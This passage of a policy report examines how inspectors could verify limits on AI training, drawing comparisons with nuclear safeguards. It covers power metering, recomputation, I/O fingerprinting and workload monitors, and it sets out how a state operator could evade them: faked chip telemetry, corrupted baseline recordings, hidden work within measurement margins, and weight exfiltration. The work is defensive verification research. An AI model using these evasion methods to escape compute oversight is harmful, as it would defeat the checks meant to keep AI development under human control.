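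The two parts of the work can also run on different machines. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of machines that updated the weights and a larger group that generated answers. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a similar division and notes that the machines generating answers could be spread over several clusters. In *AuroraRL* (2026), one central cluster trains the model while machines in different regions, rented from different cloud companies, generate the answers.

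A data center that only generated answers for someone else's training run might therefore look like a chatbot service on a power meter. Neither Kimpson and colleagues nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested this case. Network traffic might be more revealing, because the site would keep receiving updated weights and sending its answers to one place. A chatbot service sends answers to many customers, and its model changes much less often.

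The distinction between training and inference still matters for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. But a state could skip pretraining by starting from a downloaded or stolen model. Detecting the beat would then help with only the smaller part of the work.

The law does not yet account for this change. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that rules such as the European Union's AI Act base their thresholds on training computation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being reliable. An agreement would at least have to specify whether the computation used to generate answers for training counts towards its limit. Counting chips partly avoids this problem. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent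 for pretraining, so the same number of operations generally requires more chips or more time in reinforcement learning.

### Six ways to check a declared data center

If a state lets inspectors into its data centers, they can gather evidence beyond power readings. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification in their report for the research organisation RAND. They expect that each could provide meaningful evidence on its own if fully developed.

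| Layer | What it would provide | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of a chip's work that the chip itself produces | Basic versions are common, but not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | A record of data moving between chips | Designs |
| Physical sensors | Power and similar measurements, checked against recomputed work | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
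| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Answers that inspectors can compare | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Informers, intercepted messages, hacked files | In use, but hard for other states to check |

The three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready but the hardest to evaluate, because their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

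### Recomputing samples of the work

To check a declared training run, inspectors could require the developer to save the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data. They would choose some of these intervals at random, repeat the computation on their own chips, and see whether they arrived at the same weights. If a share of the intervals was false, the chance of catching at least one would be:

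chance of detection = 1 − (1 − false share)<sup>number of samples</sup>

If 5 percent of a developer's reported computations were false, rerunning 59 randomly chosen samples would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. The developer would not want to hand its model to a rival government, so the recomputation would have to take place in a data center that both sides trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as difficult. Chips can also produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat might exploit.

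Recomputation can show that the declared work is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. For that, inspectors need a balance much like the one for uranium:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − chip-hours needed for the verified work

The last term is hard to determine. By Epoch AI's figures, one pretraining run might use 15 percent of its chips' peak speed and another 35 percent. An operator that achieved 35 percent but reported 15 would have more than half its chip time free for other work. Baker and colleagues therefore want better methods for calculating how efficiently a given job should run.

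Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that measuring total energy with a power meter cannot fully rule out hidden work. The energy each operation uses depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. For Nvidia A100 chips, they calculated that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. In a test, they hid work equal to at least 41 percent of declared capacity.

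When they assumed that inspectors could also recompute the declared work under the same operating conditions, along with other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. Even a small percentage of a very large site is a lot of computing. If the same figure applied to OpenAI's site in Abilene, which has roughly 1,019,000 H100e, inspectors could not rule out hidden work equivalent to about 60,000 H100e, three times what Parshall's largest training run needs. The margin of error at a large reprocessing plant poses a similar problem.

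Parshall suggests combining meters inside a declared site with measurements from the grid to check that no power goes to hidden chips elsewhere on the property. That would help detect a secret room of chips, but not secret work on the declared chips.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes monitoring the wires between a data center and the outside world instead. A device on these wires would compute a fingerprint, or hash, of all the data that passed. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the data changes, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it.

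The inspectors would keep hashes of the data, which would stay with the operator. Later, the inspectors could pick a hash and demand the corresponding data. A secure facility would check that the data matched the hash and rerun the declared model to see whether it gave the recorded answers. The operator could not substitute a more innocent-looking record, because its hash would be different.

An operator might still smuggle information out through details such as the timing of messages or unused fields in their headers. The device would therefore retime the messages and overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides helped generate. Optical splitters would let the operator confirm that the inspectors received only hashes.

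Making the operator account for every message is the nearest thing to a way of guarding weights, because the operator could not then easily pass off a copy of them as answers to customers. The volume of traffic alone would not reveal a theft from a busy site. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token a chatbot sends carries about 200 bytes of packaging, so a service that sent a billion tokens a day would transmit 800 gigabytes, the size of Arcee's whole model, every four days.

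The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it harder to get the results of forbidden training out through the monitored wires, but it would not stop the training inside the building. Guards and cameras would have to stop anyone from carrying out a drive or installing another connection.

A cruder approach is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside, which could carry text but not the updates that distributed training requires. This probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment, but it would be less effective against training methods that exchange little data.

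Chips could also report their own work. They already provide readings of their power use, temperature and speed, but the operator's software collects them. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. One proposed solution, FlexHEG, puts a secure processor beside each chip to record what the chip does. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for testing and installation within two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the broader framework as in an early design stage.

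### Could a legal data center switch to forbidden work overnight?

A legal data center already has the chips, power and cooling that a forbidden training run needs, so its operator only has to load different software. The switch would require no deliveries or construction that outsiders could notice. This is a serious objection to any agreement that relies mainly on knowing where chips are.

A declared enrichment plant can be misused too. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors on an unannounced visit to Fordow found that Iran had changed the connections between two chains of centrifuges without telling the agency. A sample from the plant contained particles of uranium enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the inspectors found no stockpile enriched above 60 percent. A brief change in how the plant was running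 left physical evidence that inspectors could collect afterward.

A data center would leave no such particles, and the forbidden work could finish quickly. Under Parshall's assumptions about chip speed, a site as large as Abilene could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about two weeks and one of 10<sup>26</sup> in a day and a half. In practice it would take longer, because it is hard to keep a million chips equally busy on one model. Even so, inspectors could arrive too late if they visited monthly, as the IAEA prescribes for highly enriched uranium.

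Continuous monitoring might catch the switch much faster. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one H200 while it did its declared work of answering prompts and idling. The monitoring software learned this pattern and raised an alarm at anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. Kimpson then inserted 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. He excluded four that the recording cut short, and the software detected the other 188 with a median delay of three seconds.

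It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is tolerable for one chip, but monitoring a thousand chips would produce about 2,700 a day. The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters, and large services may run many more kinds of work.

The original recording is a greater weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor classifies training as normal and later misses it, with no sign of a fault. Inspectors can run a known training job to test the alarm, but Kimpson found that some corrupted recordings pass this test.

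The monitor is also little help at a site that is allowed to train models. Switching from a permitted model to a forbidden one might barely change the current, so inspectors would need to recompute samples of the work or find a discrepancy in the chip-hours.

An operator could also disconnect the meters and expel the inspectors, as a state can at an enrichment plant. That would be an obvious violation, but the training run might finish before other governments agreed on a response, and the weights could then be copied anywhere. The inspectors would still know how many chips the site had, which limits how large the run could have been. A site the size of Abilene could perform about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a month without monitoring.

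## How long does a secret program have to stay hidden?

A covert training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP might have to stay hidden for anything from five months to two years, plus the time it takes to collect and install the chips. A covert project that wanted to overtake every legal AI developer might have to stay hidden for more than ten years. The difference matters because outsiders get another chance to find a program every year it exists. If the yearly detection chance stays the same, then:

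chance of detection = 1 − (1 − yearly detection chance)<sup>years</sup>

A conspicuous program that finishes quickly can be less likely to be discovered than a well-hidden one that takes years. In an invented example, a program with a 50 percent chance of being discovered each year needs only five months, so its total chance of discovery is about 25 percent. A better-hidden program with a yearly chance of only 10 percent needs ten years, which brings its total chance to about 65 percent.

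### Building, operating and keeping the product

A covert program has to build a facility, run it and then keep what it has made. The table compares how long these steps take for the two routes to a bomb and for an AI training run.

| Phase | Centrifuges | Plutonium | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Natanz was unfinished when an exile group revealed it after two years | Al Kibar had not started up after about six years | 18 to 30 months for most large data centers, 122 days for xAI's first Colossus |
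| Operating | One year per bomb with 1,000 machines | One year per bomb at 25 megawatts, five years at 5 megawatts, then reprocessing | For 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, five months on 100,000 H100s or two years on 20,000 |
| Product | Metal or gas that lasts indefinitely | Metal that lasts for thousands of years | A file that lasts indefinitely but that newer models overtake |

A state that built as fast as xAI and then trained for five months would finish in about nine months, whereas the plants that outsiders eventually found in Iran and Syria stayed hidden for two to six years. But xAI could order its chips openly and hire whomever it liked. A covert program would have to get its chips through front companies or divert them from its own factories, which could easily take longer than the construction.

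A state can also shorten the operating phase by starting with a partly finished product, such as uranium already enriched to 60 percent or a downloaded model.

### The longest training run worth starting

A developer with few chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. The chips, methods and budget it has at the start determine how fast the run goes. A rival that waits a year can buy better chips, use better methods and spend more money, and may still finish first. Parshall uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run that makes sense:

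T = 1 ÷ (g<sub>H</sub> + g<sub>S</sub> + g<sub>I</sub>)

T is the length of the run in years. The other three terms are yearly growth rates: g<sub>H</sub> for the computing power a dollar buys, g<sub>S</sub> for the efficiency of training algorithms, and g<sub>I</sub> for spending.

The formula follows from a simple trade-off. Call the sum of the three rates g, and suppose the run has to finish on a fixed date. Its useful computation is then proportional to:

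T × e<sup>−gT</sup>

As the run gets longer, the first part grows and the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips, older methods and less money. Their product is largest when T equals 1 ÷ g.

Each rate has to be the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, which makes it a continuous rate that can be added to the others. For a strict international agreement, Parshall uses Rahman's assumptions of 6 percent a year for hardware, 50 percent for algorithms and 3 percent for spending.

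| Source of growth | Strict agreement | Logarithm | Today's rates | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar | 1.06 times a year | 0.058 | 1.37 times a year | 0.315 |
| Algorithms | 1.5 times a year | 0.405 | 3 times a year | 1.099 |
| Spending | 1.03 times a year | 0.030 | 3.5 times a year | 1.253 |
| Total | | 0.49 | | 2.67 |
| Longest useful run | | 740 days | | 4.5 months |

A developer needs about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts to complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 740 days, or about 107,000 H100s and 170 megawatts to complete it in four and a half months. If an agreement slows AI progress, a slow run no longer becomes obsolete before it ends. A developer violating the agreement can then use a site less than a fifth as large, but inspectors have more than five times as long to find it.

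They can't count on the full two years, though. By the same formula, a run half as long as the optimum still gives 82 percent of the useful computation, so a covert developer could halve its exposure without losing much computation.

The formula also assumes that a developer who waits can buy better chips with a bigger budget. A state with a fixed stock of hidden chips gains only better algorithms by waiting. With the rates of chip improvement and budget growth set to zero, the longest useful run rises to about two and a half years under a strict agreement and 11 months at today's rate of algorithmic progress.

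### The computation a hidden project needs is falling

If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, training an equally good model takes a third as much computation each year. A model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train now would take 10<sup>26</sup> in about two years and 10<sup>25</sup> in about four. If efficiency grew at the slower rate of 50 percent a year, the same reductions would take about 6 and 11 years. Judging by the number of inspections Parshall calculated, each tenfold reduction makes the search for small sites roughly ten times harder.

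More efficient chips also reduce the power signature. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computation per watt on leading machines grew by a factor of 1.34 each year. Together with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this would cut the power needed for an equally good model to about a quarter every year. Parshall's 32-megawatt run would then drop below 10 megawatts, the approximate limit for satellite detection, in about ten months. This estimate holds only if the state can keep obtaining new chips and can discover or steal any new methods companies keep secret.

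### The legal developers keep growing

Legal clusters expand while a hidden one stays the same size. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, which needed about 300 megawatts and cost an estimated $7 billion. Amazon's site in Indiana now draws more than three times as much power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that if the trend up to 2025 continues, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

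Parshall's 32-megawatt cluster would need about a ninth as much power as Colossus and less than a 250th as much as the machine projected for 2030. The gap in computing capacity would be even larger, because the newer chips would do more computation per watt.

Whether this gap protects anyone depends on what makes the hidden model dangerous. A state that wants to outdo its rivals gains little from a model they overtook years ago. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is no less dangerous after other developers train better models. Those developers might use their models for defence, but the defence might not work.

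### Plan A's estimate of more than a decade

The most detailed attempt to weigh these two effects is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. They delay superintelligence until 2040, and all AI research becomes public. The project calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

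Plan A assumes that one side might cheat as much as it can. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says the hidden project would seek a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its rivals could no longer resist. He reports that the forecasters expect gaining that lead to take "somewhere north of a decade".

A reader challenged the figure. Without a deal, the scenario has companies reaching superintelligence in about 2031, a year after the pause takes full effect. The reader inferred that the hidden project would not get there until about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years for one year's work, especially since it could read all the published research. The AI Futures Project answered that progress depends mainly on computing capacity. In that branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000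 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research and development.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions. Suppose the legal developers are one year away from superintelligence with their 100 million H100e. The hidden project has a 200th as many chips, so it would need 200 years if algorithms never improved. If they improve steadily and the hidden project can use every improvement, the time becomes:

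years needed = ln(1 + g × years needed without improvement) ÷ g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is ln of the factor by which algorithms improve each year, so a 50 percent improvement gives g = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Alexander's article assumes that a cheat hides 1.5 percent of the compute, so the table also includes a larger hidden stock of 3 million H100e, which is 1.5 percent of 200 million.

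| Hidden chips | Yearly improvement in algorithms | If no chips fail | If a fifth fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 1.5 times | 11 years | 20 years |
| 500,000 H100e | 3 times | 5 years | 6 years |
| 3 million H100e | 1.5 times | 7 years | 11 years |
| 3 million H100e | 3 times | 3 years | 4 years |

This calculation is much cruder than the forecasters' own model, so the 11 years in the first row do not confirm their estimate. But the table suggests a decade is plausible only if algorithms improve slowly or the hidden stock is small. Plan A tries to keep that improvement slow by letting legal developers grow mostly through more chips rather than better algorithms, because a hidden project can copy algorithms but not chips.

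Publishing all research is supposed to slow algorithmic progress, because companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors can use immediately. But the hidden project can use every published discovery too. According to a comment on the project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

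### What if someone finds a much better algorithm?

Some critics expect algorithms to improve in a sudden jump rather than steadily. One commenter thinks researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limiting large data centers would then achieve little, so this commenter wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as they do with some military radar technology. Another reader considers such a discovery unlikely, arguing that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing capacity. Neither offers conclusive evidence.

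Restricting publication would not stop the two governments from cheating. A third participant in the discussion pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about an extremely efficient algorithm, and either could secretly use it.

Alexander also expects the hardware needed to train a dangerous model to keep shrinking. Once an ordinary university's equipment is enough, he writes, no agreement could rely on inspection, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He therefore thinks the two governments should achieve what they want from the deal before that happens, within a few decades.

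Another critic proposed that the governments destroy many existing chips and the factories and machines that make them. This critic argued that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, and that officials are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make a small hidden project more valuable. A hoard of 100,000 chips gives a state little advantage over legal developers that keep growing, but if legal development had stopped, it might put the state ahead after years of secret work on algorithms.

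The critic thinks it more than 70 percent likely that spies would find such a project. Even a project that succeeded would then need robots, factories or weapons to turn its model into power, and other countries would probably notice those. The hidden chips also might not last long enough. The critic guesses that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and the project could not replace them if new production had ended.

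### Ten years of repairs

The hidden project in the Plan A scenario would be large compared with anything inspectors currently look for. Its 500,000 H100e would need about 400 megawatts before cooling, based on the Abilene site's 0.8 kilowatts per H100e. That is as much power as 40 sites of 10 megawatts each. If the chips were all H100s, they would need about 31,000 hands-on repairs a year at Parshall's rate of one for every 16 chips. Those repairs would keep roughly 240 to 480 technicians busy full-time, and all of them would have to keep the secret for as long as the project lasted.

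The AI Futures Project is very confident that no covert project would remain by 2040 in its scenario. This is because it expects governments to have better ways to verify what AI chips are doing, and reliable lie detectors, which do not exist yet. Even without this technology, it thinks other countries would very likely detect a project of this size, but it is less sure.

A single large training run would be far quicker. With 500,000 H100e, the project could complete 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about a month on Parshall's assumptions. An agreement meant to prevent even one forbidden model must therefore detect cheating much sooner than one meant to stop a state from overtaking everyone else.

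### Plutonium keeps its value and chips don't

A state that makes plutonium in secret doesn't have to use it soon. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapon-grade plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 decays far more slowly. Other parts of a weapon need maintenance, but a state could close its reactor, store the plutonium in a vault and still make a bomb with it decades later. Inspectors who find the reactor after it has closed may therefore be too late.

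Parshall uses the growth rates from the run-length formula to describe how quickly a completed training run loses value. At today's rates, the computation a covert project has completed loses half its value in about three months; under the strict agreement, that takes about 17 months. The model works as well as before, but others can produce an equally good one more and more cheaply.

The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb does not fall in the same way. A chain reaction dies out unless there is enough material in one place for neutrons to split more atoms before they escape. Skilled designers can manage with less than the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium, but they cannot keep halving the amount every year or two. The agency can therefore plan its inspections around the same quantity for decades. Governments would have to lower a training limit tenfold about every six years to keep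 the same models out of reach if algorithms improved by 50 percent a year, and about every two years if they improved threefold a year.

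## How far do nuclear detection odds carry over to AI?

Nuclear detection odds carry over to AI only loosely, partly because nobody has measured them. The IAEA aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detection, but only for sensitive material that a state has already declared. For undeclared sites, the only evidence is a short list of programs that outsiders eventually found, which suggests that a covert enrichment program has roughly a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year. Even if inspectors were equally good at detecting covert AI programs, they would probably have much less time to find a training run.

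### A target for declared material

IAEA inspectors can't precisely measure every container at a declared plant, so they measure a random sample. A larger sample makes them more likely to notice missing material, but each extra measurement helps less than the one before. According to Baker, the agency accepted a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

Real attempts have hardly tested this figure. Baker found that in about 50 years of full safeguards, no state had tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under inspection. Safeguards may have deterred such attempts, since a state that expects inspectors to notice diversion from a declared plant has good reason not to try it, and good reason to build a secret plant instead.

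Inspectors have no list of secret plants to sample from, and Baker concludes that the IAEA has no comparably thorough process for finding them. The 90 percent goal therefore can't be used to estimate the odds of finding an undeclared site.

### A rough yearly rate from known programs

Baker's 2023 review found repeated failures of weaker inspection systems but no known major failure of the strongest ones. However, the Additional Protocol has hardly faced a real test. The review cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None acquired a bomb as a member, although North Korea did after leaving.

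A detection system can catch every one of a few attempts and still have mediocre odds. If it has caught three out of three, its true chance of detecting an attempt could still be as low as 37 percent, because a system with those odds would catch three in a row about one time in twenty.

The exposure times of known programs give a rough yearly rate:

yearly detection chance = programs found ÷ total years they stayed hidden

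The enrichment programs of Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya stayed hidden for a combined total of about 39 years, which gives a detection rate of 4 ÷ 39, or about 10 percent a year. Six individual plants, including Natanz, Fordow and al Kibar, stayed hidden for a combined total of about 18 years, which gives a rate of 33 percent a year. The rate for plants includes the centrifuge hall that North Korea chose to reveal.

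Both rates are probably too high, because the data include only programs that somebody found. If a fifth enrichment program had run for 20 years and closed without anyone noticing, the true rate would be 4 ÷ 59, or about 7 percent. Nobody knows how many such programs there were. Data on chip smuggling have the same problem, because the cases Epoch AI could document add up to less than half of its estimate of the total.

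### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog built a model of how nuclear detection odds might change as technology improves. They are concerned with AI that helps a state build a bomb in secret, rather than with covert AI programs. They give today's ability to hide a nuclear program a score of 20 and the ability to detect one a score of 50. The difference is their measure of who is ahead:

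relative advantage = hiding score − detection score

It starts at −30, which is a large lead for the detectors. The paper contains two formulas that turn this number into a chance of detection. One is:

chance of detection = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−0.4 × relative advantage</sup>)

At −30, this gives less than a thousandth of one percent. The sign is wrong, because detectors with a large lead would almost never find anything. The other formula has the right sign and adds a minimum chance of 10 percent:

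chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e<sup>0.4 × relative advantage</sup>)

The paper's results fit this second formula, so the error seems to be in the text, not the simulations. The calibration is a more serious problem. Allison and Herzog say they chose the value 0.4 to match the IAEA's 90 percent goal, but at −30 the formula gives almost 100 percent. It gives 90 percent only when the detectors' lead is about five points. The goal also concerns declared material, whereas they apply it to secret enrichment. The formula doesn't include how long a program lasts, so it can't give a yearly chance of detection.

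The model assumes that states make one covert attempt every 20 years on average, or 0.5 per decade. Allison and Herzog support this partly by counting the programs that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, so this count also omits undiscovered programs. If AI progress soon levels off, an expected 0.17 attempts per decade go undetected, about a third of the total. If the technologies that help states hide their programs start out doubling every seven months, the figure rises to 0.40, or four attempts in five.

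Heavy early investment in better detectors reduces the 0.17 almost to zero but the 0.40 only to 0.39. Allison and Herzog present the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. Its inputs are too arbitrary to yield odds for AI, but it is a reminder that rates from past programs may not hold even for future nuclear ones.

### How reassuring is it to search and find nothing?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of a program matters. Suppose a covert program has a 15 percent chance of discovery each year, which lies between the two rough rates above. Suppose also that a government initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has such a program, and that its searches never raise a false alarm. If it finds nothing, its belief should fall to:

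new belief = prior × chance of a miss ÷ (prior × chance of a miss + 1 − prior)

The prior is the initial 20 percent. With an 85 percent chance of a miss each year, the chance of a miss over all eight years is 0.85<sup>8</sup>, or about 27 percent. The table compares this with the chance of missing a two-year training run and a five-month one.

| Time the program has to stay hidden | Chance of detection | Belief after finding nothing | Yearly chance needed to match eight years |
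|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 73% | 6% | 15% |
| 2 years | 28% | 15% | 48% |
| 5 months | 7% | 19% | 96% |

After eight years without a discovery, the government can be fairly confident that the program doesn't exist, but after only five months it has learned almost nothing. To be as likely to detect a two-year AI run as an eight-year nuclear program, inspectors would need more than three times the yearly chance of detection. They would have more time if they could also detect the developer collecting chips and preparing a site.

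The results depend on the prior. A government that started with a prior of 50 percent would still be at 42 percent after two years and 21 percent after eight.

The eight-year figure may also be too high, because it assumes that every nuclear program is equally easy to find. If half of all programs have a 30 percent chance of detection each year and the other half are too well hidden ever to be found, the average in the first year is still 15 percent, but the chance of detection over eight years falls from 73 to 47 percent. Over two years, it barely changes, from 28 to about 26 percent. Lower nuclear odds could therefore make the gap between nuclear and AI programs smaller than the table shows.

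Real searches raise false alarms. If a country without a program had a 5 percent chance of setting one off each year, an alarm in the first year would be genuine only 43 percent of the time. The government would need a way to check the alarm before acting.

### How much computing capacity could a state hide?

Researchers who study covert AI projects have mostly estimated how many chips a state could hide, not how likely others are to find them. *Covert AI Projects*, the AI Futures Project's supplement to Plan A, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before a deal takes effect and that both China's effort and American monitoring are competent. The forecasters estimate that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

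In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the chips later.

Scott Alexander's article in Astral Codex Ten gives the hidden share as 1.5 percent instead. The supplement's range is better because it is the original estimate and specifies what the percentage refers to. Alexander first applies his figure to all existing chips and later to China's alone, and the results differ widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply, including chips it can use remotely, at about 2.8 million H100e. A hidden share of 1.5 percent would be 42,000 H100e of that supply, compared with 3 million H100e of the world total in Plan A's 2029.

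In a lower estimate published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a member of its governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under the institute's draft agreement. The low end would give a covert project half the chips that Parshall's largest training run needs to finish in two years, and the high end would give it 25 times what that run needs.

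Koopmanschap and Barten start from production records and treat the roughly one million chips without a known owner as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But a government could exceed that limit by secretly taking over chips that belong to a known company.

| Source | Chips a state might hide | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10,000 to 500,000 H100e | The whole range is a personal guess |
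| AI Futures Project | 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e in 2029 | Forecasters chose the model's inputs and the size of the world's stock |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million chips at most | They judged how many more owners investigators could trace |

These numbers describe what could remain hidden after a competent search, not the rate of detection. Under every one of them, the hidden stock could be large enough to train a frontier model.

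### What changes when the target is a data center?

Weak sensors might hinder inspectors looking for covert AI programs less than expected, because sensors contribute little to nuclear detection rates. Satellites should also be better at spotting a large data center than a centrifuge plant.

The larger drop from nuclear to AI detection odds comes after a tip, when inspectors look for proof. Dust at al Kibar still held evidence of nuclear activity after Syria had cleared the ruins, but in an emptied data center inspectors would find a large power supply and no proof of what the chips had computed. Their case would be much stronger if the chips were still there, because under a treaty that required registration, undeclared chips would be a violation whatever they were doing. Servers for Parshall's largest run weigh about 330 tonnes, too much to remove discreetly at a day's notice, but the two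 servers of a 16-chip island would fit in a van.

The supply chain gives AI inspectors an advantage, at least for new chips, because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. This advantage does little to help inspectors find chips sold before a treaty, and it shrinks if the suspect state has its own chip factories.

Civilian activity provides much better cover for a covert AI program than for a nuclear one. Baker notes that states generally have no peaceful reason to keep a nuclear facility secret, so finding a secret one is strong evidence of a violation. A few unregistered servers could result from bad bookkeeping. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, so inspectors would have many innocent sites to rule out.

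They would also face more capable opponents. Iraq, Libya and Syria had small technology industries and depended on foreign equipment. The United States and China have the most chips to hide. Both run satellites and large intelligence services, so they know a great deal about what a rival can detect.

American and Soviet arms control is a closer precedent in this respect. As Baker recounts, the two countries' first agreements on nuclear missiles relied on satellites and other national intelligence, because the Soviet Union saw inspections as a cover for espionage. Later treaties allowed inspections, but only at declared sites, and left the search for secret ones to the intelligence agencies. The strongest of these verification systems had no known major failure either. But they were mainly used to count missiles, bombers and submarines. Unlike an AI training run, developing a new missile also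 requires flight tests, which other countries can track.

Tips would also be harder to trust. The IAEA can investigate an American tip about a smaller country and give the result some international credibility. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would each supply much of the intelligence about the other, so each could dismiss the other's evidence as hostile.

Inspectors' rights could be stronger for AI than in the nuclear case, since no treaty has fixed them yet. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a violation. However, all the strongest nuclear systems, including the Additional Protocol, replaced weaker ones that had failed or proved too limited. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that governments can quickly strengthen. That approach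 works only if the first serious failure is survivable. Inspectors were able to dismantle Iraq's unfinished nuclear program, but they would not be able to recall a dangerous AI model after copies had spread.

### Would informers be more useful than sensors?

Informers probably carry over to AI better than sensors do, at least against a project that needs hundreds of people. The tips about Natanz and al Kibar didn't depend on any property of uranium. An engineer at a hidden data center could likewise reveal where it is and what it is for, and analysts could then check the building in satellite images.

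The number of insiders matters a great deal. If each has the same small chance of reporting the project in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is:

chance of a report = 1 − (1 − chance per person)<sup>number of people</sup>

| People who know | If each has a 0.1% yearly chance of reporting | If each has a 1% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
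| 500 | 39% | 99% |

These chances are invented, because nobody has measured how often insiders report a secret state project. But they show that even very loyal staff become a risk in large numbers. About 160 people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of reporting, would by themselves produce the 15 percent yearly detection chance in the earlier example.

MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to progress. A member of its governance team guesses that without the top 500, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. If that is right, inspectors could track these 500 people and ask questions when several left for unexplained government work. Nuclear inspectors have no right to track scientists this way, although intelligence agencies do track them.

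The estimate assumes that people still do the research. AI models now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research, so a covert project may need fewer and fewer experts. A state that only wanted to repeat a known training method would need fewer still. At Parshall's repair rate, 10 to 20 technicians could maintain the 20,000 chips in the largest run. Even if each had a 1 percent yearly chance of reporting the project, the chance of a report would be less than 20 percent a year. Guards, electricians and suppliers would also know something, but many might not know what the chips were for.

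A state can also choose loyal people, keep them isolated and threaten their families, which would weaken both whistleblower programs and interviews. An intelligence agency may need years to recruit a source, and a training run could finish before then.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make informers more important because it will make technical intelligence cheap for everyone, fill the information environment with disinformation and perhaps weaken the security of electronic communications. But the article also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents. China and the United States would both have that technology, so informers could become both more valuable and harder to protect.

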